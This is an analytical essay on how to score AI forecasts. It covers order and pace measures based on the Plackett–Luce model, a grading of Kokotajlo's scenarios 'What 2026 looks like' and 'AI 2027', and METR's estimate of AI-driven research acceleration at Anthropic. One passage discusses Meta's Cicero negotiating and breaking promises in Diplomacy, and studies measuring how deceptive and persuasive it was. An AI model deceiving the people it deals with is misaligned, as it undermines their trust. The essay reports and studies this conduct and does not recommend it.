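| Forecaster | Yearly rates for A, B, C | Order score | Date score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | −1.10 | −7.02 | −8.12 |
| Twice as fast | 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 | −1.10 | −7.94 | −9.04 |
| Reversed | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | −2.71 | −7.41 | −10.12 |

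The forecaster who expected everything to happen twice as fast loses points only on the dates. The one who had the rates the wrong way round loses most on the order. (Measuring time in months would change all the date scores by the same amount, so only the differences between forecasters mean anything.)

The reversed forecaster also loses 0.39 on the dates, even though its three rates add up to the same total as the original forecaster's. After A arrived, the two remaining milestones were the ones it expected soonest, so the long waits that followed were more surprising. The score splits exactly into an order part and a date part, but the date part also reflects errors of order.

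A single short list is also poor evidence of a probability forecaster's skill. Even if the rates of 3:2:1 were exactly right, there would be a 1/4 chance of seeing one of the three orders with a probability below 1/6. The forecaster would then score worse on order than someone who knew nothing and gave each of the six possible orders a probability of 1/6.

### Why a shared pace cancels out

Doubling all three rates left the order score unchanged because each fraction in the Plackett–Luce model divides a rate by a sum of rates, so the doubling cancels. More generally, if one common pace multiplies every milestone's rate, the probability of an order does not depend on that pace.

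Medical statisticians have relied on the same cancellation since the 1970s. In the Cox proportional hazards model of patient survival, each patient's risk of dying at any moment is a baseline shared by everyone, multiplied by a factor for that patient's characteristics. The baseline can vary over time in unknown ways, but Cox's partial likelihood doesn't require estimating it. For each death, it uses only the probability that this patient, among all those still alive, was the one who died. *Efficient Bayesian Inference in the Cox Model via Rank-Ordered Likelihood* (Ohigashi, Orihara and Sugasawa, 2026) shows that this is a Plackett–Luce probability and that the baseline drops out of it. *Gone with the Record* (2022) describes what remains as information about relative risks.

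The pace of an AI scenario therefore needn't be constant. If a boom in chip production doubled the rate of every milestone for one year and a recession then halved it, the dates would change a great deal but the probability of each order would stay the same. A grader can score the order without working out how fast AI was moving, provided the forecaster's rates all rise and fall by the same factor.

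The model also applies to the five milestones from the start of the section. Suppose the forecaster assumed constant rates and meant the forecast months as average waits, so that A has a rate of 1/6 a month, B 1/12, and so on. The forecast order then had a probability of only 4.0%, whatever the pace. The shuffled order had a probability of 1.5%, nearly twice the 0.8% it would have if every order were equally likely, so this forecaster deserves a little credit for the order even in the shuffled world.

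A more confident forecaster would score worse than chance on the shuffled order. Suppose this forecaster thinks each milestone is unlikely to arrive early and becomes steadily more likely as time passes. One standard way to model this, a Weibull distribution with a shape parameter of 3, cubes the weights in the Plackett–Luce formula. The forecast order then has a probability of 23%, but the shuffled order has only about 0.45%, roughly half the probability it would have by chance. Kendall's tau is 0.4 for both forecasters, but their log scores differ because one was much surer of the order.

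### When pace changes the order

The cancellation fails if events speed up some milestones more than others. AI companies use the same mathematics, the Plackett–Luce model, to learn people's preferences from their rankings of AI answers. Nagpal (2025), in *Preference Models assume Proportional Hazards of Utilities*, similarly warns that the model will probably misjudge those preferences when the underlying rates are not proportional.

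Vila and Almeida (2026), in *Characterizations of independence between order statistics and rank indicators*, consider two milestones whose dates are independent and can fall at any moment. They show that the date of the first arrival is independent of which milestone arrives first if and only if the ratio between their rates stays constant. With more than two milestones, constant ratios are still sufficient.

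AI milestones could break the condition. Suppose a software milestone could arrive at any time, while a robotics milestone has to wait for a factory that opens in month 24. An arrival in month 10 must then be the software milestone. If extra investment triples both rates but does not open the factory any sooner, software becomes more likely to come first, so the change of pace also changes the probability of each order.

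The early arrival of mathematics may be partly a case of this, since extra computing power helps with proofs immediately but does much less for weddings or laundry. A forecaster can get the order wrong because money flowed into one field or because they misunderstood what the field required. These are different mistakes, but they would look the same in both tau and the order score.

### Milestones that have not arrived

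Most graders have to score a scenario before its last milestone arrives. They know only that the missing milestones fall after the grading date, which statisticians call censoring. Ignoring those milestones makes progress look too fast, because the ones that have already arrived tend to be the early ones. At month 18 in the shuffled world, A, B and D have arrived, and their log ratios give a pace multiplier of 1.10, although the final figure will be exactly 1.

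The grader can at least set an upper limit on the multiplier for the whole list. C and E must take longer than 18 months, so the multiplier cannot exceed 1.17, its value if both arrived just after that. It has no lower limit, because either might never arrive.

Censoring can affect the measurement of order less than the measurement of pace. If D has arrived and C has not, D came first, no matter when C arrives. At month 18, the grader in the shuffled world knows the order of every pair except C and E. Seven of those nine known pairs are concordant. In the slow world only A has arrived, so the grader knows the order of just four pairs, all concordant. Slow progress therefore leaves less evidence about order, even if the capabilities end up arriving in exactly the predicted order.

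The Plackett–Luce model works well with unfinished lists. Turner and colleagues describe "top n" rankings, in which the first few places are known and everything else ranks lower. For the shuffled world at month 18, the grader multiplies the probabilities that B came first, A second and D third, counting C and E as competitors each time. With constant rates the result is 3.9%, compared with 1.7% by chance. As *Bayesian mixture of Plackett-Luce models for partially ranked data* (2015) explains, this equals the sum of the probabilities of every complete order that starts B, A, D.

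If a grader stops scoring on a fixed date, such as month 18, the number of milestones that have arrived depends on the pace, so pace affects the measure of order. *Beyond first-order asymptotics for Cox regression* (2015) recounts a result by Kalbfleisch and Prentice that the partial likelihood is exactly the probability of the observed order only under a restricted form of censoring. Otherwise, that probability also depends on the baseline rate and on why some dates are missing. A grader can avoid this problem by deciding in advance to score the order of a fixed number of arrivals, such as the first three, whenever they come.

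Waiting for every milestone to arrive also brings diminishing returns. *Gone with the Record* notes that late events carry less stable information because few candidates remain. In the toy example, any of the five milestones could arrive first, but the fifth is already known once the other four have arrived.

### Disputed dates and ties

Every method so far assumes that the grader knows when each milestone arrived, but those dates can be disputed. Suppose a company demonstrates B in month 6 in the shuffled world, but the public can't use it until month 13. Choosing the later date for B, just one of the five milestones, raises tau from 0.4 to 0.6, because A now comes before B as forecast. It also cuts the pace multiplier from 1.00 to 0.86.

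It can be hard to tell whether a milestone has been reached at all. Cotra recounts on Planned Obsolescence that she asked two AI models whether an AI agent had organised a child's birthday party. One thought it had probably happened without anyone documenting it, and the other thought it probably hadn't happened. In such cases, a grader can give each milestone an earliest and a latest defensible date. If the ranges for two milestones don't overlap, their order is clear. Otherwise, the grader should calculate the results for both possible orders.

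Two milestones may tie because a single product achieves both, or because the grader knows only the quarter in which each arrived. Turner and colleagues distinguish ties that hide a true order from ties that are real outcomes, like a drawn football match. If the order is hidden, the grader can add the probabilities of the orders that fit. For example, suppose A and B arrived in the same quarter and C came later. A forecast with rates of 3:2:1 for A, B and C gave that result a probability of 1/3 for ABC plus 1/4 for BAC, or 7/12.

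The Breslow approximation, a common shortcut in medical statistics, keeps both tied items among the competitors for both places, which would give 1/3 here instead of 7/12. The error is usually small when a few patients out of thousands die on the same day, but large in a list of three milestones.

If ties are real outcomes, pace and order can't be measured entirely separately. Ohigashi and colleagues describe a version of the Plackett–Luce model in which time moves in steps and several events can happen in one step. Its probabilities depend on the overall size of the rates as well as their proportions, because faster arrivals produce more ties. Someone who dates milestones only by year will find more ties when AI moves quickly, and so will learn less about the order.

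Forecasts can contain ties too. In the 2016 survey medians that Levermore used, 15 of the 32 tasks were forecast to be ten years away, so at least 105 of the 496 pairs of tasks had no predicted order to grade. Counting these pairs as errors would be unfair to the researchers, but leaving them out hides how often the researchers predicted no order.

### Milestones that depend on each other

The late start in the earlier example shows how one mistake can be counted several times when milestones depend on each other. Every milestone was a year late, and the pace multiplier was 0.54. But if each milestone had to wait for the one before it, the forecaster was wrong only about the first step. The other four gaps were six months long, as forecast. Averaging the log ratios of the five gaps, instead of the five dates, gives a pace multiplier of 0.80.

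Which figure is fairer depends on how the milestones are supposed to be related. The gaps between milestones are the right thing to grade in a scenario like *AI 2027*, which sets its later dates by adding delays to earlier ones. Grading the gaps makes little sense if the milestones were supposed to be independent, and it fails entirely when a milestone expected later arrives first, because the gap becomes negative.

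Dependence also makes it hard to infer an order from separate forecasts of dates. Suppose a forecaster is certain that B will take twice as long as A, but has no idea how fast AI will move. A might arrive in month 3, 6 or 12, with B in month 6, 12 or 24 respectively, so the forecaster is sure that A will come first. A grader who saw only the two lists of dates and treated them as independent would find A first in just six of the nine combinations, with two ties and one reversal.

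Surveys with a separate question for each milestone show when people expect milestone A and when they expect milestone B, but usually not when they would expect B if A came late. A forecaster who wants credit for a predicted order should state its probability directly, or at least say how the dates depend on each other.

A log score requires a probability for every possible date, so separate forecasts also need some processing before anyone can score them. AI Impacts' surveys ask each respondent for only three points per milestone. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, found that earlier analyses had fitted a type of curve that could match two of the points but not always the third. One respondent gave a milestone a 90% chance of arriving within 150 years, and the fitted curve gave it 99.98%. If the milestone still hadn't arrived by then, the respondent's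 own answer would earn a log score of −2.3 and the curve would earn −8.5. Using curves that matched all three points hardly changed the combined forecast, so the poor fit is mainly a problem when scoring individuals.

### Which milestones should count?

The measured pace depends on which fields the list covers and how the grader divides it into milestones. Suppose the grader splits milestone A in the shuffled world into three similar milestones, all forecast for month 6 and arriving in month 12. The pace multiplier falls from 1.00 to 0.82 because one late development now counts three times.

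Seven of the 15 quantitative predictions *AI 2027* made for 2025 concerned computing power, and Lifland and Kokotajlo thought these deserved less weight than their number would give them. Averaging by category gave a pace between 58% and 66% of the forecast, while averaging the individual predictions gave 75%. By August, Lifland and colleagues put the pace at 70% to 90%, but they had removed some older predictions from the calculation, so part of the apparent acceleration may come from that change.

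The order of the remaining milestones is less sensitive to deletions, at least in theory. According to *Statistical Inference for Incomplete Ranking Data* (2017), rankings of any subset of items in a Plackett–Luce model follow the same model with the same weights. If a grader drops B, the forecast probability that A comes before C does not change. But deletions can still change the score for the observed order. Dropping C from the shuffled world removes two of the three discordant pairs and raises tau from 0.4 to 0.67, so a grader who chooses the list after seeing the results can influence the score.

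Giving each field its own pace multiplier makes such choices easier to see and reveals differences that an average conceals. In November 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) used an estimate by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, to calculate how much AI was speeding up AI progress at Anthropic. If the estimate is right, that acceleration was five months ahead of *AI 2027*, although the August average for the whole scenario had been behind schedule.

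## How well did a 2021 story about 2026 hold up?

*What 2026 looks like*, Kokotajlo's first scenario, is continuous prose with one entry per year. It has no list of dated milestones, which a grader needs to measure pace and order, so the grader must first decide what counts as a prediction. Only a few weeks of 2026 remain, so nearly all of the scenario can now be graded.

Alexander gave the most enthusiastic verdict, writing on Astral Codex Ten, "He got it all right," though he made exceptions for US chip controls, the board game Diplomacy and AI propaganda. Alexander had worked on *AI 2027*, so he had a reason to be generous. Someone who scored the scenario line by line found just over half of the predictions completely right.

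### A line-by-line grade

Kokotajlo posted *What 2026 looks like* on the forum LessWrong, and in February 2025 another member published an evaluation of its entries for 2022 to 2024. The grader listed everything that could reasonably pass for a meaningful prediction, including the remark that hype was building in 2022 and an estimate of the computing power used for the largest training run of 2024.

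Each prediction got a correctness score of 0 if it was clearly wrong, 1 if ambiguous or a near miss, and 2 if clearly right. It also got a difficulty score, from 1 for something people already knew to 5 for a prescient claim that wasn't based on an existing trend.

| Mark | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | All years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 7 | 5 | 7 | 19 |
| Ambiguous or partly right | 1 | 4 | 4 | 9 |
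| Wrong | 1 | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| All marks | 9 | 10 | 16 | 35 |

The evaluation lists totals of 8 ambiguous and 6 wrong predictions, but its yearly figures add up to 9 and 7. The grader may have added two predictions late and not updated the totals. By the yearly figures, the score is 19 of 35, or 54%.

The share of correct predictions fell from 78% for 2022 to 44% for 2024. The grader had expected a decline, but this one could be due to chance. Randomly shuffling the 25 marks for those two years would give 2022 a share at least this high about 11% of the time.

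Overall, the grader thought Kokotajlo had judged the pace of progress remarkably well. His technical claims seemed more accurate than his claims about society, and if anything, he had underestimated what AI could do.

This is useful evidence, but the grader spent about an hour on the marking and relied mostly on intuition. The grader changed several marks after Lifland, who was about to publish *AI 2027* with Kokotajlo, saw the first set, but Lifland didn't check every mark. Other readers disagreed with some of the marks. The grader considered the prediction that 2024 would bring no substantially bigger models one of the most impressive. Collier, who interviewed Kokotajlo for the magazine *Asterisk* in 2026, counted it as a miss because companies did train some bigger ones. The grader also thought Kokotajlo was wrong to predict that hype would begin to fade in 2024, but another reader thought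 he was exactly right.

Counting errors favors cautious writers. To reward boldness, the grader multiplied each prediction's correctness by its difficulty, giving a score from 0 to 10. Kokotajlo averaged 3.37. An earlier study using the same method gave the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov 2.50, but Asimov was looking 36 years ahead on average, so the comparison is hardly fair. The method also favors reckless writers, because a near miss on the hardest kind of prediction earns 5 points, a correct statement of common knowledge earns only 2, and there is no penalty for a wrong answer.

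How difficult a prediction seems also depends on who is judging it. Kokotajlo later recalled that people he knew at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2021 had thought the scenario was about right, so some predictions that looked prescient to outsiders may have been close to the consensus among insiders.

### Letting a model do the marking

The grader also tried to automate the job with o3-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI. The model listed 29 predictions, and the grader accepted 23 of them, including two the grader had missed. It also merged separate predictions and made up dates. For example, it turned a passage in the 2024 entry about China's plans for Taiwan into a prediction for 2030, then graded it as though 2030 had already happened.

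The grader compared the model's marks with their own only for 2022 and 2023, because the model's knowledge ended in October 2023 and it had no web access. On the scale from 0 to 2, the model's correctness marks differed from the grader's by 0.75 on average. Judging by the yearly counts, giving every prediction full marks would have produced an average difference of only 0.47. Yet the grader found the model's written explanations generally compelling. Today's models would surely do better, but a grader who uses one should check a sample of its marks rather than rely on how sensible its explanations sound.

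### What went right and what went wrong

Sorting the main claims by the kind of error is more informative than giving a single mark for correctness, which doesn't distinguish a wrong date from a wrong cause.

| Claim | In the scenario | In reality | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot revenue covers training costs | 2023 | 2023 | Right |
| Models reason in text before answering | 2024–25 | About then | Right |
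| AI agents become useful | 2025–26 | 2025–26 | Right, by another route |
| US–China chip battle with export controls | 2024 | Controls from late 2022 | Right, but early |
| AI plays Diplomacy like an expert | 2025 | Late 2022 | Right, but early |
| Chip shortage eases | 2024 | Shortage got worse | Wrong |
| AI propaganda splits the internet | 2024–26 | No such split | Wrong |

The story predicted that by 2023 the biggest models would cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train and would earn that back within a year or so. Collier notes that by the end of 2023 OpenAI's revenue was running at more than $2 billion a year, and that few people in 2021 were predicting anything like it.

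The claims about reasoning are more impressive because they describe a technique. In the 2024 entry, models write notes to themselves as they work, though they get distracted and often end up producing gibberish. By 2025, developers care less about making models bigger than about letting them run longer before they answer. They do this with what Kokotajlo called "bureaucracies", systems in which several models call on each other and check each other's work. People now call the notes "chain of thought" and the bureaucracies "agent frameworks".

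Kokotajlo told Collier that he made his predictions by asking what the obvious next step was after each technology. A model that predicts text well can be turned into a chatbot. A chatbot can write more text for its own use and search the web, and then several can work together. He thinks he "kind of got lucky with nailing the exact years". If so, he deserves more credit for the order than for the dates, because his reasoning explains why one step follows another but not how long each step takes. One reader of the scenario suspected that someone writing in two-year instalments might tell much the same story at half the speed.

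Kokotajlo's view of the story's pace also changed. In a comment on *What 2026 looks like*, he said he had expected the models of December 2022 to be somewhat better than those the public could use. By 2026 he thought he had underestimated how widely AI would spread, since he had predicted only hundreds of millions of regular chatbot users.

### Chips: an early hit and a miss

In the 2024 entry, China and the United States are "in a full-on chip battle now, with export controls and tariffs". Alexander treats this as a forecast that controls would begin in mid-2024, about a year and a half later than they did. But the sentence describes the situation in 2024, and does so accurately, though the word "now" and the absence of any chip battle from the 2023 entry suggest that Kokotajlo imagined it as something new. In a scenario written in yearly instalments, it is often unclear whether a claim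 is about an event that happens that year or a situation that exists by then, so a grader has to decide.

Kokotajlo's other chip forecast was wrong. He predicted that the shortage would ease in 2024 because the industry had built "lots of new fabs" (chip factories). Instead the shortage intensified, especially for high-bandwidth memory, and Collier says nearly all the new factories were late. The LessWrong grader found that seven had opened between 2022 and 2024, but only three seemed able to make chips relevant to AI, and none could make the most advanced ones. Kokotajlo agrees that he probably overestimated how fast factories would appear.

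Collier suggested that this was part of a pattern in which people who expect rapid AI progress underestimate how long things take in the physical world. Kokotajlo called that a myth and pointed out that he had not predicted robots everywhere, and that AI had spread through society faster than he expected. The second point doesn't answer the objection, because companies can sign up chatbot users without building a physical product for each one. But one mistake about factories is too little evidence to establish a general bias.

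The scenario includes a new chip shortage in 2026, so a grader who read only that year's entry would probably mark it correct. But in the story, the shortage comes when demand catches up with new factories after a period of relief, and in reality that relief never came.

### The propaganda that didn't split the internet

Propaganda takes up much of the story's 2024 and 2026 entries. Political campaigns train models to shift people's opinions, and chatbots nudge their users towards approved views. By 2026 the internet has divided into territories run by the Western left, the Western right, the Chinese Communist Party and Vladimir Putin, and most people stay mostly within one. A Christian coalition founded by Mormons has its own email client, social network and payment processor.

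"I think I basically missed this," Kokotajlo told Collier. One of his explanations is that many technology companies openly leaned left in 2021 and moderated their platforms accordingly. He assumed they would continue and that AI would make them better at it. Instead, that kind of moderation went out of fashion, and some of the companies moved towards Donald Trump.

Collier objects to giving the scenario partial credit for the existence of politically distinct platforms such as Truth Social and Bluesky, because the scenario made the split a consequence of AI, and people did not need AI to set up rival platforms. Kokotajlo conceded the point. He also said that the effect of AI propaganda could be as large as he had predicted, or negligible, without anyone realizing it, because the people running bot farms don't publish their results. That may be true of covert influence, but the division of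 the internet into four territories would be hard to miss, and that part of the forecast clearly failed.

Kokotajlo changed his prediction about how chatbots would talk about themselves, which raises a different problem. In the scenario, companies at first try to stop chatbots from claiming to have feelings, but users find this boring, and by 2026 popular chatbots describe their pains, pleasures and political grievances. In October 2023 he reversed the forecast, reasoning that a handful of companies controlled the best models and could resist the demand for franker chatbots. In 2026 he said the original was partly right, because companies had begun to give their models more varied personalities, but that he had probably put too much weight on market forces. A grader should score the 2021 version as the scenario and the 2023 version as a separate forecast, so that he doesn't get two chances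 at the same question.

### Diplomacy in full

Diplomacy is a board game for seven players, each controlling a European power on the eve of the First World War. They negotiate in private, make promises they are free to break, and then all move at once. In Kokotajlo's entry for 2025, AI learns to play as well as human experts. Developers make a giant language model part of a larger system, then train the whole system by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards), partly in games against people on a website that attracts a million gamers. In 2026 the same technology, trained on more games, finally produces AI assistants that work.

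The real milestone came three years early, on 22 November 2022, when Facebook's owner, Meta (2022), announced Cicero, a system that plays Diplomacy. In *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues report that Cicero played 40 games in an online league against 82 people. Its average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its opponents, and it ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game.

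Kokotajlo seems to be too hard on his own forecast when he questions whether Cicero played as well as human experts. He told Collier that it was "kind of cheating" that the league's players did not know they were facing an AI. As he remembered it, Meta's team thought that players who knew could trick Cicero into giving up its resources. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) reports a further two dozen games in which players were asked which opponents they thought were AI. They could reliably pick out Cicero, and it still won nearly every game, including games against top players. However, these players had to work out which opponent was the AI, so the games don't show how Cicero would do against people who knew from the first move.

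Winning may not be the right test, however, because Diplomacy appealed to AI researchers as a game of persuasion. Wongkamjan and colleagues also had copies of Cicero play each other 180 times, with only three of the seven able to send messages. Even the most useful kind of message added only 0.2 supply centers (the territories that decide the game), with a 95% interval from −0.5 to 0.9. Playing as France instead of Russia added 2.8. The researchers concluded that Cicero won through strategy and was less persuasive and less deceptive than human players.

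Cicero also worked differently from the system in the scenario. Its language model had 2.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), whereas Kokotajlo's models of 2025 have trillions. Bakhtin and colleagues trained it to imitate messages from about 40,000 human games. A separate planning module chose the moves, and the language model wrote messages to fit them. Only the planning module was trained with reinforcement learning, so Cicero's training didn't turn a language model into a general agent. In a review of *What 2026 looks like* soon after ChatGPT came out, Kokotajlo acknowledged that Diplomacy had arrived sooner than he expected but "in a less generalizeable way".

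Kokotajlo told Collier that he had expected research on game-playing systems, from the 2010s, to merge with research on language models. It did, but companies applied reinforcement learning to coding, mathematics and web research instead of games, and that training produced the useful agents of 2025. He had overlooked how expensive it is for a model to process the video in most computer games, and how little extra revenue a game-playing chatbot would bring in.

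A grader could call his structural claim right or wrong, depending on how generally they state it. Reinforcement learning did turn language models into agents, but what he wrote is closer to the claim that training on games would do so, which was wrong. In 2025 he argued that ordinary chatbots would probably start beating human experts at Diplomacy if they could practise on enough games against people. That may be true, but it replaces a forecast of what developers would do with a claim about what they could have done, which is much harder to refute.

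### Which results count as hits?

The LessWrong evaluation stopped at 2024, so it never marked the Diplomacy prediction. Suppose a grader uses its scheme and gives every version of the claim a difficulty of 4, the mark for predictions that are above trend or oddly detailed:

| Version of the claim | Verdict | Score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| AI plays Diplomacy like an expert by the end of 2025 | Right | 8 |
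| AI first does so in 2025 | Near miss | 4 |
| AI does so after reinforcement learning on a giant language model | Wrong | 0 |
| The technology developed for Diplomacy makes AI assistants work | Wrong | 0 |

All four are fair readings of the same two entries, so a reader can quote the first to praise the scenario or the last to dismiss it.

The same choice affects the seven main claims. If a claim must get the outcome, date and route right to count as a hit, only two qualify, those about revenue and reasoning. Ignoring the route adds agents, for three hits, and ignoring dates as well adds chip controls and Diplomacy, for five. These seven are the most discussed claims, not a random sample, so the proportions are weak evidence about the scenario as a whole. But the difference in standards shows how Alexander could say that Kokotajlo got nearly everything right while a stricter reader of the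 same text could say that he got most of it wrong.

Kokotajlo predicted that AI would play Diplomacy at an expert level before assistants worked, and this happened, so a grader would record a concordant pair. But he chose that order because he thought the first would lead to the second, and it didn't, so checking the order isn't enough to judge his forecast.

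## Is the world behind AI 2027 or ahead of it?

*AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's second scenario, is easier to grade than his first because it gives many dated figures for benchmark scores, revenue, computing power and AI's contribution to research. Its authors have graded those figures themselves. In February 2026 they found that the world was moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace. In November they concluded that the process driving the story, AI speeding up the development of AI, was five months ahead of the scenario. Both findings can be right because they concern different quantities at different times.

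### How fifteen predictions became 65%

Lifland and Kokotajlo graded 15 quantitative predictions for 2025 and estimated pace multipliers for them, which compare the actual pace of progress with the forecast pace. For example, OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the scenario appeared in early April 2025, and the scenario has the leading AI company reaching $500 billion in June, two to three months later. OpenAI was worth that much in October, after about six months, so its valuation rose at between a third and a half of the forecast pace.

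That calculation works only once the milestone has arrived. Before then, a grader can measure how much of the forecast gain had happened by the forecast date. For example, SWE-bench Verified tests whether AI can fix real faults in software. AI 2027 predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it rose to 74.5%. That is 2.5 of the 13 expected points, or 19%.

In the last step, Lifland and Kokotajlo sorted the predictions into categories, took a mean or median for each category, and then averaged the results. This produced the range of 58% to 66%, depending on which average they used, and the headline figure of about 65%. Without the categories, the 15 predictions had a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

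They preferred the lower figures because the seven predictions about computing power would otherwise make up nearly half the result. They are mostly uncertain about what capabilities a given amount of computing power will produce, and they can track capabilities directly. This is a good reason, and it is to their credit that they chose the less flattering number. Computing power was mostly on schedule. If those seven predictions averaged 100%, the other eight must have averaged about 53% to produce a mean of 75%. The median is higher than the mean because a few very slow items pulled the mean down.

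### What the average hides

The individual results differ so much that someone could use them to call the scenario either much too fast or slightly too slow.

| Quantity | In the scenario | What happened | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best SWE-bench Verified score | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% | Far behind |
| Value of the leading company | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October | Behind |
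| AI's speed-up of software research | Rises during 2025 | By the end of 2025, about where the scenario had started | Behind |
| Computing power | Grows quickly | Grew about as forecast, except perhaps in the largest training run | Mostly on pace |
| Coding time horizon | Two versions of the forecast curve | One set of measurements | 1.04 or 0.66 |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion | Slightly ahead |

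Respondents to AI Digest's forecasting survey for 2025 made similar errors. They overestimated the SWE-bench score for the end of 2025, expecting 88% when the result was 81%, and underestimated revenue. AI companies could evidently sell their products before the products did as well on this test as people expected.

The two figures for the coding time horizon compare the same METR measurements with different curves. The time horizon is the length of programming task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that AI completes with a given reliability, here 80%. METR's measurements were rising 1.04 times as fast as a typical run of AI 2027's April 2025 model, chosen from the runs in which a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027. They were rising only 0.66 times as fast as the curve in the published graph, which contained an error.

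The right curve depends on what the grader wants to know. Readers in 2025 saw only the faulty one, so it is the fair standard for the forecast as published. The other curve is a better test of the model, although the authors chose that run afterwards, when they could see how events were going. The choice of curve alone could therefore move a single category containing this prediction from on schedule to a third behind.

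The most damaging shortfall was in how much AI sped up software research, because every milestone after the superhuman coder depends on it. The AI 2027 team had lowered its estimate of how much AI was already helping in early 2025, so its new estimate for the end of the year was about the same as its original one for the start of the scenario. A critic of the grading pointed out that, by the team's own estimate, the speed-up was only 17% of what it had predicted, and objected that the 65% average mainly reflected measures such as benchmark scores and data centre construction. The objection is strong, because an average that gives the research speed-up the same weight as a company's share price is little guide to whether the rest of the scenario will follow.

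The team also checked the scenario's descriptive claims and found most of them on pace. AI agents did appear in mid-2025, and they were unreliable and struggled to attract many users. But some of the claims were easy to get right. The team acknowledges that companies were already training models to follow a written specification when the scenario came out. The team was wrong about the race between companies. It expected one firm to lead by three to nine months, but now thinks the lead among the top American companies was at most two months.

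*Checking in on AI-2027*, an early outside check, rated progress more favorably than the authors did. It put progress about a month behind and found that every prediction for August 2025 had essentially come true by the end of September. Five months of the scenario had therefore taken six months, a pace of about 0.83. Not every prediction had fully come true, since the SWE-bench score was still below its mid-2025 forecast at the end of the year.

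### The gap narrows

In July 2026, the authors added a note to their February grading that preliminary analysis of newer data suggested progress at about 75% of the pace in AI 2027. On 16 August, Lifland and colleagues published a fuller update and put the figure at 70% to 90%, depending on which quantities they included and how they averaged them.

By then they had dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, which included one of the worst misses, and the computing predictions for late 2025, which had mostly been on schedule. These deletions probably pull the average in opposite directions. Dropping old predictions is reasonable for measuring the current pace, but a forecast that failed in mid-2025 is still part of the scenario's record.

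The August update also found an error that a pace multiplier handles badly. The scenario's section on early 2026, about the automation of coding, had been "very on-point", but in the next section China wakes up to the importance of AI, merges its AI projects and makes a great effort to get computing power. The authors had seen no sign of this, though they said they were not experts on China and would only probably have heard if it had happened. They thought the scenario was about right to put the best Chinese models six months behind, since one index put the gap at seven months.

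Counting China's awakening as a miss doesn't quite fit the rest of the grading. In AI 2027, it happens in mid-2026, about 15 months after publication. At 75% of the forecast pace, 15 months of forecast events take 20 months, so the awakening wasn't due until December 2026. A grader who allows extra time for capabilities should also allow it for political events. But then almost any missing event can be excused as late, unless the grader sets a deadline in advance.

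The team's largest error in August was about public attention to AI. Their chosen survey showed no rise in the importance people attach to AI. They wondered whether they should have picked another measure, because AI seemed much more prominent than a year earlier. They may well be right, but a forecaster who changes the measure after a miss should report the results for both measures.

Revenue, by contrast, was ahead of the scenario. Todd notes that the scenario had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. That was already more than the $55 billion that the story's leading company reaches in 2026. Since late 2025, the top company's revenue had roughly doubled in the story and more than tripled in reality, though the real leader had changed from OpenAI to Anthropic. The scenario follows one fictional leader, so comparing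 it with whichever real company is ahead at the time gives the real figures a small advantage.

### METR's estimate of the pace at Anthropic

In the August update, AI's speed-up of research was still far behind the scenario and lower than the other measures. The evidence for it was also poor. Estimates of how much faster AI made programmers ranged from 1.04 times, the low end of the range in a METR study that probably understated the effect, to 4 times, the average in a survey of Anthropic's own staff. Kokotajlo's middle estimate was 2 times.

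METR published better evidence on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its researchers had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, from August to October, interviewing about 15 employees and examining internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR takes donations and doesn't accept payment for such work, though AI companies give it access and free use of their models.

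The main measurement is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3.

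Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from other developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that either Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case part of the doubling is not real, or Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, the researchers were confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain the change, but thought other factors had probably played a larger role in late 2025. Outsiders can't check the 80% estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, though METR was free to disclose this and publish its broad conclusions.

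### Are the two measures the same?

Lifland and colleagues estimated from METR's results that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI. (Raising 2 to the power of 0.8, one way of crediting AI with 80% of a doubling, gives 1.74.) They based their estimate of a five-month lead on that number.

A value of 1.7 in November looks slightly behind schedule only because it measures something different from the scenario's speed-up, which reaches 1.9 at the end of 2026 according to the February grading. The 1.9 applies to software research, meaning the search for better algorithms and training methods. The 1.7 applies to overall progress, which also depends on how quickly companies add computing power, and AI does much less to speed that up.

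Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, shows how to convert a speedup in software research into a speedup in overall progress. (Cotra works at METR but had no part in this assessment.) If software and computing power normally contribute equally to progress, and only software research speeds up, it must go three times as fast to double the overall rate, since the average of 3 and 1 is 2. Cotra estimates that it must go 2.5 to 3 times as fast.

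A second conversion translates a speed-up in software research into a speed-up in researchers' work. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, so making them work twice as fast doesn't double their discoveries. In the simple model Cotra uses, labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, and discoveries rise with the square root of labour. Researchers would therefore have to work nine times as fast to make software research three times as fast.

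The table applies these two assumptions, with equal shares in both, to 1.7. The team cited this figure twice, in August as a colleague's estimate for labour and in November as its own estimate for overall progress.

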